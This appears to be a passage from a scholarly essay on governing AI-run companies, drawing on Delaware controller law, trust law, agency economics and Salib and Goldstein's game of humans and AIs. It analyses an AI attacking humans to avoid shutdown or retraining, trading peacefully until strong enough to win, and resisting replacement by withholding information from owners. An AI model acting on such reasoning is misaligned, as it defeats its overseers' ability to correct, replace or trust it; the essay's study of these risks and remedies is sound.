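A more pessimistic argument, which does not depend on keys or on anybody breaking the law, is that humans might enter an AI economy owning all the capital and still lose their importance in it. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class held most of the capital in most societies and ran their politics. It seemed perfectly placed to own the new economy, but within one or two centuries it had become minor or irrelevant, even in countries that had no political revolution.

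Part of the argument is familiar from Berle and Means. Investors spread their attention over many companies and can prevent only the worst abuses in any of them. AI managers would be faster and better informed than human ones, and might coordinate with one another more easily. These conditions would make the manager's conflict severe, but better supervision might still resolve it. The case for seeing the AI as a controller depends on the further claim that the owners' position would keep getting worse.

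To keep all the gains from an AI economy, owners would have to give each AI the least it would accept. They could do that only if they knew what each AI could achieve. Landlords came close to doing this with tenant farmers, because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield. But they had no idea what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept part of the gain and reinvested it. The agency rent in the earlier worked case, where Alder paid an agent $5,000 more than its effort had cost, is a gain lost in the same way. Owners also couldn't capture all the gains by buying a small share of everything, because much of the growth would be in new firms that needed little outside money.

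A small loss matters if it repeats. Suppose humans start with the whole economy and lose 1% of their share in each round of investment. After *n* rounds they hold 0.99ⁿ of it, which falls below half in the 69th round. If they lose 5% each round, it takes only 14 rounds. Fast growth would probably shorten each round. If each round took three months, 69 rounds would take about 17 years.

Humans could lose half the economy and still become richer. If the economy grew by 10% in each round, they would be about 360 times as rich after 69 rounds as they were at the start. But they would have lost relative power, which matters if control follows wealth.

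The calculation also assumes that nothing ever comes back. Let ℓ be the fraction of the human share that leaks to AIs in each round, and let *r* be the fraction of the AIs' holdings that returns to humans. The human share then stops falling when the two flows are equal, at

*r*/(ℓ + *r*).

| Fraction of AI holdings recovered each round | Where the human share settles if 1% of it leaks each round |
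|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 4% | 80% |
| 9% | 90% |

Even a modest recovery would leave humans with a lasting share instead of one that shrinks to nothing. One source of recovery is taxes. Arbel and colleagues suggest taxing A-corps' assets and redistributing the money, and think this might distort AIs' choices less than taxes distort people's, because an AI may have no clear sense of leisure. AIs would also buy land, electricity and chips from firms that paid dividends to humans. So the argument needs a reason why recovery would stay close to zero. One possible reason is that AI-run firms would become powerful enough to resist taxation, but that is a political claim that the arithmetic doesn't support.

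A second weakness is that somebody has to own leaked value. The industrialists could own factories, vote, and leave their fortunes to their children, but present law gives AI systems none of these rights. If Alder's AI overpays for steel, the money goes to the humans who own the steelmaker. In an A-corp, everything the AI accumulates belongs to the company, and the humans still legally own 100% of the company however little they receive.

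But this answer also points to the strongest case for the controller view. Suppose a human is the registered owner of an A-corp with $100 million in assets, and its AI reinvests every dollar, forever, in a project he cares nothing about. A buyer who expected no dividend, no sale of the company and no liquidation would pay him nothing for it. The owner would have lost the full value of his company even though the AI had not taken title to any of it.

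### Whether a controller needs shares

The economic case for treating an AI as a controller is stronger because it holds no shares, even though a controlling shareholder must, by definition, hold some. A party with no shares bears none of the loss it causes, whereas minority holders can expect the Lunds to lose a little themselves when they hurt Alder. Whether an AI would want anything that hurt Alder is a separate question.

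The objection is stronger as a legal argument, though not conclusive. Delaware's courts have decided many cases about stockholders who allegedly controlled a company without a majority of the votes, and two are especially useful here.

KKR Financial Holdings was a finance company that the investment firm KKR formed in 2004. According to Morris Nichols' *Court of Chancery Provides Guidance* (2014), all of its officers were KKR employees, it was "completely reliant" on a KKR affiliate for its daily management, and it would have owed a significant fee for ending the arrangement. Sullivan & Cromwell (2014) adds that the contract made the company hard to sell to anyone else. When KKR proposed a $2.6 billion merger in 2013, shareholders sued, claiming that KKR was a controller even though it held less than 1% of the votes.

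The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2014. Potter Anderson's *In re KKR Financial Holdings LLC S'holder Litig* explains that the question was whether KKR controlled the twelve directors so that they could not freely exercise their judgement. KKR had no right to appoint directors and no veto over them, and a board committee had negotiated better terms from KKR and recommended a deal at a 35% premium (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Delaware Reaffirms that Corporate Control Lies in the Boardroom*, 2014). Delaware's Supreme Court also rejected the claim, according to Frost Brown Todd's *Delaware Supreme Court Says that Minority Stockholder Which Manages Company’s Day-to-Day Affairs*.

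Like KKR, Alder's AI runs the business from day to day, has no meaningful stake, and would be expensive to dismiss. Under the ruling, a firm's dependence on its manager does not amount to control as long as the directors can still refuse the manager.

The Court of Chancery was more suspicious of Elon Musk, who held about 22% of Tesla when its board granted him a pay package in 2018. By 2024 the package was worth about $56 billion. The court treated Musk as a controller for the purposes of the grant and cancelled it. According to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*, the court reasoned that a "distortion field" had kept the board from negotiating at arm's length. Tesla then sent its shareholders the court's opinion and asked them to vote on the pay again. Holders of most of the disinterested shares voted in favour, but the court refused to change its decision.

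On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously restored Musk's pay package. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of CEO Compensation Package* (2025) explains that cancellation was an improper remedy because the parties could not be returned to their original positions. The shareholder who sued received $1 in damages. Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Pay Package* and Bell, Kristy and Grasso's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission* both note that the court left open whether Musk had been a controller. The appeal therefore did not settle whether an executive can control a company through its directors' awe of him.

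*How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2025) describes two schools among Delaware's judges. The functional school looked at every source of influence over the business and accepted that a smaller stake could support control, while the other dismissed claims of control more readily. After influential commentators attacked the functional approach as a novelty, the state legislature chose a formal definition. Pollman and Will (2025) think the courts had confused two problems. A director or officer who disables the board's judgement can trigger strict review in any case, so a judge need not also call her a controlling stockholder. This point is sensible for human executives, and it would let Alder's owners challenge an AI's influence without first settling whether the AI is a controller.

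The new definition became law on 25 March 2025, the date that Mayer Brown's *Conflicted Director, Officer, and Controlling Stockholder Transactions* (2025) gives for the governor's signature. Under the Delaware Code, there are three ways to be a controlling stockholder:

- holding a majority of the votes;
- having a right, "by contract or otherwise", to get one's own choice of directors elected to a majority of the board's voting power;
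- holding at least a third of the votes and having authority to manage the business, if the two together give as much power as a majority stake.

Neither KKR's stake nor Musk's would have been large enough for the third route. The second route does not mention shares. If Alder's contract with its AI supplier let the supplier name five of the nine directors, the supplier could be a controlling stockholder without owning any stock. So the objection rests on a misreading of the statute, even though the statute uses the term "stockholder".

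It is right about the AI itself, however. The definition covers a "person", which software probably is not, and an AI that is merely indispensable has no right to choose directors. Another section of the code allows a company's charter to give the board's powers and duties to someone else. A party that ran Alder under such a charter would not need to choose directors, so it might fall outside the definition despite having more power than most controllers.

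Delaware law would thus probably treat Alder's AI as it treated KKR, as an influential outsider that answers to a free board. That classification determines who owes which duties, but it doesn't establish that the board is free in practice. The directors of KKR Financial Holdings could hire their own advisers and compare KKR's offer with what they knew of the company. If everything Alder's directors know about pumps, prices and rivals comes from the AI, they may be able to refuse its proposals without knowing when they should. Someone asking the functional school's questions would notice this dependence, which the formal definition was not designed to detect.

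### Protecting owners who cannot remove the AI

If the AI is a controller, the owners need protections that work while it stays in charge. The obvious first one is human approval of deals between AI-run firms. Suppose the AI that runs Alder also runs Birch Metals, another human-owned company, and has Alder pay Birch $20 million for castings worth $12 million. The AI has no shares, and therefore no votes to exclude, so all of Alder's shareholders can vote on the deal except those with a material interest in Birch. Their vote is a much stronger check than the minority has against the Lunds.

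The exception may cover many people. A fund with 8% of both companies loses $640,000 on its Alder shares and gains $640,000 on its Birch shares, so it has no financial reason to care. The overpayment also nets to zero for humans as a group, since it moves $8 million from one set of owners to another. An AI makes all human owners poorer together only if it spends their money on something none of them wants. For example, it could buy computing power at the market price from an unrelated supplier and use it for a project of its own. Approval rules for conflicted deals would not cover that purchase, so the owners would also have to approve a budget for the AI's computing and check what the computing was for.

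Humans could not vote on every contract. If Alder buys 10,000 things a year from 40 suppliers, they could instead approve each supplier once a year with a limit on total spending, which would also stop the AI from splitting a large purchase into small ones. They would have to give approval before the firm buys anything, because the Tesla appeal shows that a court may be unable to undo a bargain after one side has performed it, and nobody can return computing power that an AI has already used.

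Mandatory distributions would leave less money under the AI's control. Alder earned $8 million and paid out $3 million. If its charter required it to pay out 60% of profits, the owners would receive $4.8 million. But the AI could spend $3 million on its own project and record it as an ordinary cost, which would reduce profit to $5 million and the payout to $3 million again. A fixed sum of $4.8 million a year would prevent this, but in a year when Alder really earned only $2 million, it would have to borrow or sell assets to pay the other $2.8 million. Either rule would also stop the company from keeping that money for a good investment. In an A-corp, the bank would have to release the payment without the AI's signature, because otherwise the AI could decline to make it.

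Disclosure could work better against an AI controller than against human controllers, who can hide transfers among the one-off items in the accounts. Every act of an A-corp would carry a signature that investigators could trace from the token back to the master key. The registry could also publish the limits of each system's authority, so that a supplier's software would reject an order above them. These records would show who authorised a payment, but not whether the price was fair.

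They also would not show whether two AI-run firms were related. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of the same AI, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The two might cooperate, or each might fight for its own booking. If copies of one model run Alder and Birch, a regulator cannot tell from that fact alone whether the firms bargain with each other as independent or related parties. A cautious rule would treat them as related unless they proved otherwise. Both firms would then have to disclose which developer's system runs them and what instructions it has.

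Exit rights suit owners who have given up on influencing the AI. The A-corp footnote gives a single owner the strongest version, the power to take the assets and close the company. How much this protects him depends on what the assets would fetch. If Alder is worth $100 million as a working business but only $60 million in pieces, owners whose only threat is to close it will put up with an AI that leaves them with $61 million. A right to sell their shares back to the company at the full $100 a share would protect them better, but if holders of 30% of the shares left at once, Alder would have to find $30 million.

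The sellers would also need somewhere else to invest. A minority shareholder who sells to get away from the Lunds can buy shares in a company that the Lunds do not control. If the same AI ran most large companies, Alder's former shareholders could avoid it only by investing in things that no AI manages, and they would give up whatever extra profit AI-run firms earn.

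## The case that neither model fits

Alder's owners may have to restrain someone other than the AI, although the manager view and the controller view both treat the AI as the party to restrain. If the AI faithfully follows its instructions, the people who write them run the company. The AI may also have more in common with a trustee than with anyone in company law. And if the law let it own property, it could deal with humans on its own account.

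### The people behind the instructions

Suppose Alder gets its AI from Quill, another invented company, which trained the system and keeps the right to update it. A few of Quill's executives add a standing instruction to buy computing from Quill whenever its price is no more than 5% above the cheapest offer. Alder spends about $10 million a year on computing, so the instruction can cost it up to $500,000 a year. If the same system runs 200 firms of this size, Quill can collect up to $100 million a year. The AI has done what it was built to do and keeps none of the money.

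Quill owns no shares in Alder, so *a* = 0 in the stake inequality, as it is for the AI. But the benefit *B* is now cash that goes to people who can spend it, so we can explain why Quill's executives would write that instruction without a theory of software's motives.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that, under the law, AI systems belong to the companies that create them, which may prompt, copy, modify or delete them at will. The two conclude that the leaders of those companies will make essentially all the decisions about what happens to the systems.

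Owning shares in Quill would not help much, because engineers and executives decide how the AI should behave, and a person with 100 shares has no direct way to influence them. People who expect shareholders to inherit the wealth that AI creates assume that the AI will do what shareholders want. That assumption is especially weak if AI is advancing quickly, since shareholders elect a board once a year and executives can change an instruction in an afternoon. If a government took over the project, officials would decide how the AI should behave instead. Alder's shareholders have even less influence, because most of them own no shares in Quill.

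A faithful AI could also strengthen existing controlling owners. Suppose Quill stays out of Alder's affairs and Alder's board, which the Lunds elect, writes the AI's instructions. If the Lunds told a human chief executive to overpay for the family's foundry, she might refuse, resign or warn the minority shareholders, but an obedient AI would sign the contract.

On this view, the remedy is to govern who sets the instructions. Alder's contract with Quill could require Quill to show the directors every standing instruction, and every proposed change before it takes effect. Purchases from Quill could require the approval of shareholders with no stake in Quill, and instructions about deals with the Lunds could require a majority-of-the-minority vote. Training can give a system the same preference for Quill that a written instruction would, so an auditor would also have to run perhaps a thousand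 trial purchases in which Quill charges slightly more than its rivals, and count how often the system chooses Quill.

This argument depends on the AI being faithful, but Salib and Goldstein write that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals humans want. It may also be easier to train an AI to follow general moral rules than to obey a particular group of people. Such an AI might refuse to enrich Quill, but it might also refuse to enrich Alder's shareholders.

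A second objection is that the argument supports the controller model. Quill decides what Alder does, Alder's shareholders cannot dismiss Quill's executives, and money leaves Alder through related-party transactions. The objection is mostly right about remedies, but it matters that the controller is human, because a court can question Quill's executives under oath and make Quill repay what it took. Courts would find it much harder to restrain an official who set the instructions with the backing of the state.

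### The AI as trustee

In a trust, one person hands property to a trustee, who manages it for the benefit of others, who may be children or people not yet born. Beneficiaries often cannot sell their interests and can usually remove the trustee only for good cause, and nobody can launch a takeover bid for a badly run trust. The owners of an AI-run firm might be in a similar position if they could not follow what the AI was doing or easily dismiss it.

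Trust law protects beneficiaries by banning self-dealing almost completely. Langbein (2005), in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, explains that a trustee must act solely in the beneficiaries' interest. Under the "no further inquiry" rule, if the trustee has a personal interest in a transaction, the beneficiaries can have it cancelled without showing that it was unfair. An Ohio court wrote in 1875 that judges cancel such deals "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud". If Alder were a trust and the Lunds its trustees, the beneficiaries could undo the purchase of the family's foundry even at the fair price of $12 million.

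The rule can punish people who did no harm. In a 1955 Illinois case, a farmer named Colbrook rented land from Mrs Gleeson, who died fifteen days before the planting season and left him as her trustee. Good tenants were hard to find at short notice, so he renewed his own lease for the year and told two of the beneficiaries. The court accepted that he was honest and that the trust had lost nothing, but it still made him hand over the profit from his crop.

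Company law began with the same rule but replaced it over the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries with disclosure and approval by directors who have no conflict. Langbein gives several reasons for the difference. Companies often benefit from trading with their own directors, who may be suppliers, lenders or customers. A board also has other members who can judge the deal, while most American trusts have a single trustee. And shareholders of a listed company can sell their shares.

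Langbein thinks the strict rule has outlived its purpose. English judges settled it around the start of the nineteenth century, when the Court of Chancery was very bad at establishing facts. Witnesses gave written answers to questions lawyers had drafted in advance, so nobody could cross-examine them, and until 1813 the court had only one judge. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, said in 1803 that no court could discover the truth in most of these cases. Courts can now make both sides produce documents and answer questions in person, and trustees keep far better records. Langbein would therefore let a trustee defend a deal by proving that it was prudent and in the beneficiaries' best interest.

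American lawmakers have adopted a similar standard for people who manage someone else's affairs under a power of attorney. An article on the legal commentary website JD Supra quotes the provision as an example of weakening the duty.

An AI could recreate the conditions that Langbein says are gone. If Alder's AI writes the company's records and explains its decisions in words that may not match how it reached them, a judge would face much the same problem as Lord Eldon. The argument for relaxing the rule for human trustees would then support keeping it for AIs, at least until courts learn how to examine them. That might not take long. Unlike with a human trustee, a court could run a copy of the AI on the same decision many times, with and without the conflict of interest, and see whether its choice changed.

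To enforce the ban, a court would need to know what counts as the AI's own interest. A trustee who buys trust land for himself is easy to identify, but an AI that owns nothing has no account of its own. The ban would therefore have no effect unless the law also covered deals with the developer or with other firms that run on the same model, and any project the AI pursued without permission. The court would also need records that the AI could not alter, and a developer or insurer to pay whatever the AI could not.

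Someone would also have to bring the case, and Alder's small shareholders have as little reason to sue an AI as they had to campaign against a wasteful chief executive. Charitable trusts have a similar problem because no particular person is entitled to their money. American law usually leaves enforcement of these trusts to the state's attorney general, and a public official could do the same for AI-run firms.

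Langbein's standard would require a court to know more, because the court would have to decide whether the deal was good for the owners. Some scholars would have the court look at the trustee's reasoning as well. Galoob and Leib, in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, argue that loyalty depends partly on how a person deliberates and how her deliberation connects with her actions. *In Fiduciaries We Trust* defends the view that someone who gives the beneficiary's interests no weight for their own sake is disloyal, however well she behaves. An AI that treated Alder's owners fairly only because it expected an inspection would fail that test, and its conduct alone would not reveal its motive. Under the strict rule, the court would not have to settle the question, because a conflict would be enough.

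The best objection to the trustee model is that a busy company could not operate under its ban on self-dealing. Suppose 30 of Alder's 40 suppliers run on the same AI model as Alder, and the law treats their contracts with Alder as self-dealing. Alder orders castings from one of them for $12 million. If the market price falls to $9 million, Alder's owners can cancel the order and save $3 million, but if it rises to $15 million, they will keep the contract. Those suppliers would charge a great deal for that risk, or refuse to sell to Alder.

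This danger arose in one of Langbein's cases. An executor named Ely had guaranteed to buy a property from an estate at the price an outsider had offered, so that the estate could look for a better bid. No better bid came, the outsider did not renew his offer, and Ely had to buy. Years later, presumably because the property had gained value, some of the beneficiaries had the sale cancelled, even though the judge agreed that the price had been fair.

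Trust law allows an otherwise banned deal if a court approves it in advance. Alder could get approval once a year for whole classes of routine purchases and keep the strict ban for payments to the developer or for the AI's own projects. But the more classes it exempted, the closer its rules would come to ordinary company law.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein consider AIs that fight humans, not ones that embezzle from them. The AI they describe has different goals from humans, can plan strategically, and has some chance of escaping human control but could not be sure of winning a conflict. They model humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, while an AI attack means permanently preventing humans from pursuing their goals.

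| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. They end up with 2,000 between them, when they could have had 6,000 by ignoring each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

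Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

Giving the AI a right not to be deleted would not be enough either. Humans could still make it work for them, but they would have to treat it better, transferring some amount *t* of their 5,000 to it. The AI would obey only if *t* were above the 1,000 it could get by fighting. Humans would prefer this to leaving the AI alone only if they kept more than 3,000, so *t* would have to be below 2,000. Salib and Goldstein use 1,500, which meets both conditions. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, *t* would have to be above 1,000 and below 999, which is impossible. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because humans would gain by breaking it.

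Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. Suppose each such trade is worth 3 to each side. A court can enforce a contract this small, but not a promise not to destroy the other side, because the courts might not survive the attack. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking at the start. Salib and Goldstein argue that both sides would therefore rather keep trading.

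The result depends on how the two sides value the future. Suppose each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before because it comes later. An endless series of trades is then worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. At one trade a week, that allows a discount of about 3% a year. An AI that discounted the future more than this would do better to attack, however many trades were on offer, although at a thousand trades a day the problem would almost disappear. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. The model also fixes the prize for attacking at 5,000, even though decades of trade would leave more to seize.

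Even with these rights, both peace and conflict are stable outcomes, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack first. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while humans could still dominate the AIs, because giving up that advantage would show that humans intended to cooperate.

Trade also has to stay worthwhile for the AI. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of billable work, so she pays an accountant $300. An AI that was better than humans at everything might hire them for the same reason. If it were short of computer chips, it could save the chips for more valuable work and pay people to maintain its servers. But if it were short of energy, which people also need to live, keeping them alive might take energy worth more to the AI than their work.

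Salib and Goldstein cite research suggesting that trade promotes peace among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis in an experiment became more likely to vote for peace after being given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares. This is encouraging, but the people in these studies could not copy themselves or quickly become far more capable than their trading partners.

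### An AI with its own property

An AI that trades vaccine designs for computing power is neither a manager nor a controller, because it is not in charge of anyone else's property. Each side exchanges what it owns and looks after its own interests. The AI would owe Alder delivery of what it promised, as a steel supplier would, but not loyalty. In the A-corp, by contrast, humans own the company that holds the assets.

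The distinction no longer holds if the same AI also runs Alder. It would then have somewhere to send Alder's money, as the Lunds do with their foundry. Whether this would make it more likely to take from the owners depends on how much it stands to lose. An AI with a lawful income has less need to steal, and if it owns property, it could lose some of it to a fine.

Suppose the AI owns a foundry and has Alder pay it $20 million for castings worth $12 million, with a one-in-four chance of getting caught. Getting caught would have to cost the AI at least $32 million to deter it, which means returning the $8 million overpayment and losing another $24 million of its own. An AI with only $5 million would take the money. Property rights could therefore make a poor AI more tempted to take from Alder and a rich one less so. The contract game doesn't capture this, because it assumes that every breach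 ends in court.

The simplest remedy is to separate the roles, so that an AI with its own property may sell to Alder but not run it. If the owners want it to do both, they could hold some of its property as security and treat every payment to it as a related-party transaction. Salib and Goldstein also want duties to accompany the rights. AIs might have to disclose what they use computing power for, and the law could forbid them from buying weapons or political influence, or from improving their own abilities without human oversight. When a breach helps an AI gain power, Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much it helps, since the breach may cause no immediate harm.

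These duties respond to the most serious objection to the proposal, that an AI could trade peacefully until it was strong enough to win a war with little loss. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen but think rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. They argue that conflict is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights delay it. That follows from their first table, but they acknowledge that other starting games are possible. In some of those, humans and AIs might have left each other alone without any new rights, so giving AIs the means to grow rich would be riskier.

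The model is also limited for Alder's shareholders because it treats humanity as a single player. Each trade earns humans 3, but the model doesn't determine which humans receive it. Even if the whole gain went to Quill or to the Lunds, peace between humans and AIs would still be worth keeping for humanity as a whole.

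## Whether the owners could replace the AI

The manager view and the controller view differ mainly on whether Alder's owners could replace the AI. They have the right to, since the directors can end the contract and the shareholders can replace directors who refuse. But that right may be of little use if the AI has far more information about the company than they do, or if Alder would struggle to run without it.

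### Having the right to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, because her own guess would probably be worse. He then has real authority, even though she still has the right to overrule him.

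Suppose Alder needs a new factory. One possible site would earn the owners $10 million, a second would earn them nothing, and the rest would lose money. The AI prefers one of the first two, and six times in ten its favourite is also the best site for the owners. It finds out which site is which 90% of the time. The owners make their own study, which succeeds with probability *q*. If it succeeds, they pick the best site whatever the AI proposes. If it fails, they accept the AI's proposal, which is worth $6 million to them on average, or build nothing if the AI has no proposal. Before the cost of the study, their expected gain in millions of dollars is

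10*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.9 × 6.

| Chance that the owners know the best site (*q*) | AI's proposal goes through unchecked | Owners overrule the AI | Average gain to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | 29% | $9.1 million |
| 50% | 45% | 18% | $7.7 million |
| 10% | 81% | 4% | $5.9 million |
| 0% | 90% | Never | $5.4 million |

The owners have the same legal rights in every row, but by the last one the AI makes every decision that anybody makes.

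An outsider would struggle to tell which row Alder was in. Owners who know the best site only 10% of the time overrule the AI in about 4% of cases. Owners who know it 80% of the time would overrule it just as rarely if the AI agreed with them 95% of the time instead of 60%. A board that almost never rejects a proposal may therefore be well served, or it may not know what it is approving. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their agents, but warn that agents may hold back proposals they expect to be rejected.

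The owners may also move down the table for good reasons. With the AI described above, each percentage point added to *q* is worth $46,000 to them. If the AI always found the answer and agreed with them 95% of the time, a percentage point would be worth only $5,000, so they would sensibly spend much less on checking. Real authority would pass to the AI on merit, but the owners would then be poorly placed to notice if a developer's update made it worse.

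Urgency has a similar effect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the sooner an opportunity will expire, the less time the boss spends investigating before she approves it. An AI that can decide in seconds could make almost any human investigation look too slow. Having many owners usually reduces investigation too, because each owner can free-ride on the others' efforts.

But owners who know little still have some power. If some proposals could do serious harm, the owners can refuse to approve anything until the AI produces evidence that rules the harm out. Aghion and Tirole mention this in a footnote. It works only if the owners can verify the evidence, such as a land survey from an independent firm.

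Owners may also be able to overrule an AI more freely than they could a person. In the model, a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so the boss can do better by leaving him alone. If an AI works equally hard however often its owners overrule it, they don't have that reason to leave it alone.

Sometimes a boss can reverse a decision only at a cost. If Alder's AI may start projects without approval, and stopping one costs $2 million, the owners will tolerate any project that costs them less than that. Aghion and Tirole apply the same reasoning to shareholders who regain control of a company through a takeover. When removal is expensive, even someone with very few votes can be secure in their position, as some chief executives and outside managers have been.

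### Chief executives whom boards cannot afford to lose

*Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (Hamdani and Kastiel, 2023) describes chief executives who have power because investors believe that nobody else could do the job as well. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, held less than 2% of its shares. In 2013, 73% of the votes supported a non-binding proposal to separate the roles of chair and chief executive, both of which he held, but Netflix ignored it. Between 2013 and 2020, twenty-five proposals to change how the company was governed won majorities, and Netflix consistently disregarded them.

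The shareholders kept re-electing Hastings anyway. Six of his colleagues received less than half the votes in at least one election, but the company's voting rules let them stay. According to Hamdani and Kastiel, Netflix agreed to more standard arrangements only after its share price fell sharply in early 2022.

More independent directors would probably not have helped. A director who is entirely loyal to shareholders may still defer to a star CEO because she too believes the company needs him. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) reports that the Delaware judge who treated Elon Musk as a controller of Tesla drew on this idea.

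Hamdani and Kastiel emphasise that a star's power is limited in ways that a majority shareholder's is not. If investors think a chief executive adds 5% to a company's value, they will put up with her only while she costs them less than that, which at Alder would be $5 million. Investors can also lose faith in a star. John Schnatter founded the pizza chain Papa John's, owned almost 30% of it and appeared in its advertisements. After he made remarks that hurt sales and the share price, he lost his post as chief executive and later resigned as chair. The board then adopted a poison pill to stop him from buying control.

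Entrenchment is protection from removal that does not depend on performance, so a star who deserves the reputation is not really entrenched. But reputations can outlast the talent that earned them. Hamdani and Kastiel cite research showing that the sudden loss of a young, recently appointed chief executive tends to hurt share prices more, while the sudden departure of an older, entrenched one brings shareholders large gains on average. Economists have also argued that chief executives can make themselves harder to replace by choosing investments that are worth more under their own management.

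An AI might find it harder than Hastings did to stay indispensable, because its developer can sell the same system to every pump maker. Its advantage over the next-best system would protect it. If Alder's AI adds $20 million to the company's value and a rival system would add $19 million, Alder's AI is safe only while it costs the owners less than $1 million plus the cost of switching.

### Managers with a termination fee

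An outside manager can also be secure because its contract makes dismissal expensive. KKR Financial Holdings, a finance company, had no employees of its own and was run by a KKR affiliate. Its shareholders failed to persuade a Delaware court that the affiliate controlled the company. *In re KKR Financial Holdings LLC Shareholder Litigation* (Bouchard, 2014) sets out the terms on which the company could dismiss the affiliate.

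If the company ended the contract without cause, it generally had to give nearly six months' notice and pay a termination fee of four times the manager's average annual fees over the previous two years. Those annual fees were $60.5 million in 2011 and $65.8 million in 2012. The shareholders who sued calculated that dismissing the manager at the end of 2012 would have cost $252.6 million, when the company had $221.9 million in cash. If a new manager had charged half as much, the company would have needed eight years to recover that sum. Before the merger talks, one director asked whether KKR would reduce or drop the termination fee, and KKR refused.

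The company also depended on KKR for information. Most of its assets had no observable market price, so it valued them with a model, using estimates that KKR supplied and controlled. Shareholders therefore needed KKR's estimates to judge how well KKR was managing the company.

None of this made KKR a controller in law, because shareholders elected the board every year. Kirkland & Ellis' *Controlling Stockholders in Delaware* (2014) adds that the company had fully disclosed the arrangements to shareholders beforehand. Disclosure lets investors pay less for the shares or stay away, but it does not make the manager easier to remove afterwards.

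Fees of this size also occur at real estate investment trusts, which own property for their shareholders. The Deal's *Activists Seek REIT Renovations* reports that AR Global, which managed two such trusts, asked for $375 million to cancel its management agreement. The trusts expected their new structure to save $54 million a year, so recovering the fee would take nearly seven years.

It is less clear how much owners lose by having an outside manager. *Debt, Agency and Management Contracts in REITs* (1998) found that American trusts with outside managers earned over 7% a year less than those that managed themselves. Both kinds of trust got similar amounts of cash from their properties, but those with outside managers spent more on corporate costs, especially interest. Advisor Perspectives' *East vs West of Property Investing* (2023) cites an Ernst & Young study that put the gap at 2.4 percentage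 points a year. In that study, though, outside managers did better among American trusts with less than $2 billion in assets. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the termination fees, because the two kinds of trust also differ in other ways.

A termination fee entrenches a manager more fully than a reputation does. Netflix's shareholders could have dismissed Hastings without paying a fee once they lost faith in him, but KKR Financial would have owed its manager a fee for any dismissal without cause, even if every investor thought the manager mediocre. On the other hand, the amount of a fee is stated and both sides have to agree to it. If an AI supplier asked Alder for a similar term, the directors could refuse to sign.

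### Four obstacles to replacing an AI

**Judging its performance.** Suppose Alder's AI wastes $1 million a year, and luck typically moves the company's profit by about $3 million from one year to the next. Even if the owners knew what a good system would earn on average, they would need 36 years of accounts before the shortfall was twice the margin of error. Competition among suppliers could make that wait much shorter. If one system ran a hundred similar companies and a rival ran another hundred, a $1 million gap in average profit would be more than twice the margin of error after a single year, as long as each company's luck was independent of the others'.

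An AI could be easier to judge than a human chief executive because it could run a hundred similar companies at once, which would let owners compare results. But the comparison would need accounts that the AIs did not write, and it would miss damage that takes years to appear, such as the effects of neglected research. If there were many suppliers, the difficulty of judging an AI would be a smaller obstacle to replacing it, but it would remain.

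As assumed earlier, replacing the AI would cost Alder $30 million and months of lost production. Quill, the invented company that supplies the AI, could therefore charge almost $30 million more than its rivals before Alder would gain by leaving. Alder could also become more dependent over time if the AI chooses machinery that works only with Quill's software and the employees who once planned production retire.

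Having many suppliers to choose from would help Alder most before it signs, when it could make Quill promise to pay for a future handover. After that, a rival might cover part of the $30 million cost of switching to win Alder's business, but it would expect to earn the money back. Alder could do more for itself by keeping a second system ready. If that cost $1 million a year and reduced the cost of switching to $5 million, the owners could credibly threaten to switch over any loss above $5 million. Without such preparations, they could remain dependent on one supplier even if dozens were available.

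**Replacements that are the same.** Suppose one model in five has a hidden fault, such as a tendency to overpay certain sellers. If five suppliers had each built their own model independently, the chance that all five had the fault would be about 1 in 3,000. If all five had licensed the same model, the chance would be 1 in 5, and switching suppliers would not remove the fault. Real competition would solve this problem, but Alder could not confirm that by counting brand names. It would have to know which model each product ran on and how similar the models' training had been.

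An AI could resist replacement by withholding information from its owners. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains by keeping his boss uninformed if the chance to get his own way is better for him than her informed choice. In the case of Alder's factory site, the AI gets its preferred option 60% of the time when the owners know enough to choose, and 90% of the time when they don't. If it cared about getting that option, it would do better to keep quiet, though whether an AI would care is a separate question.

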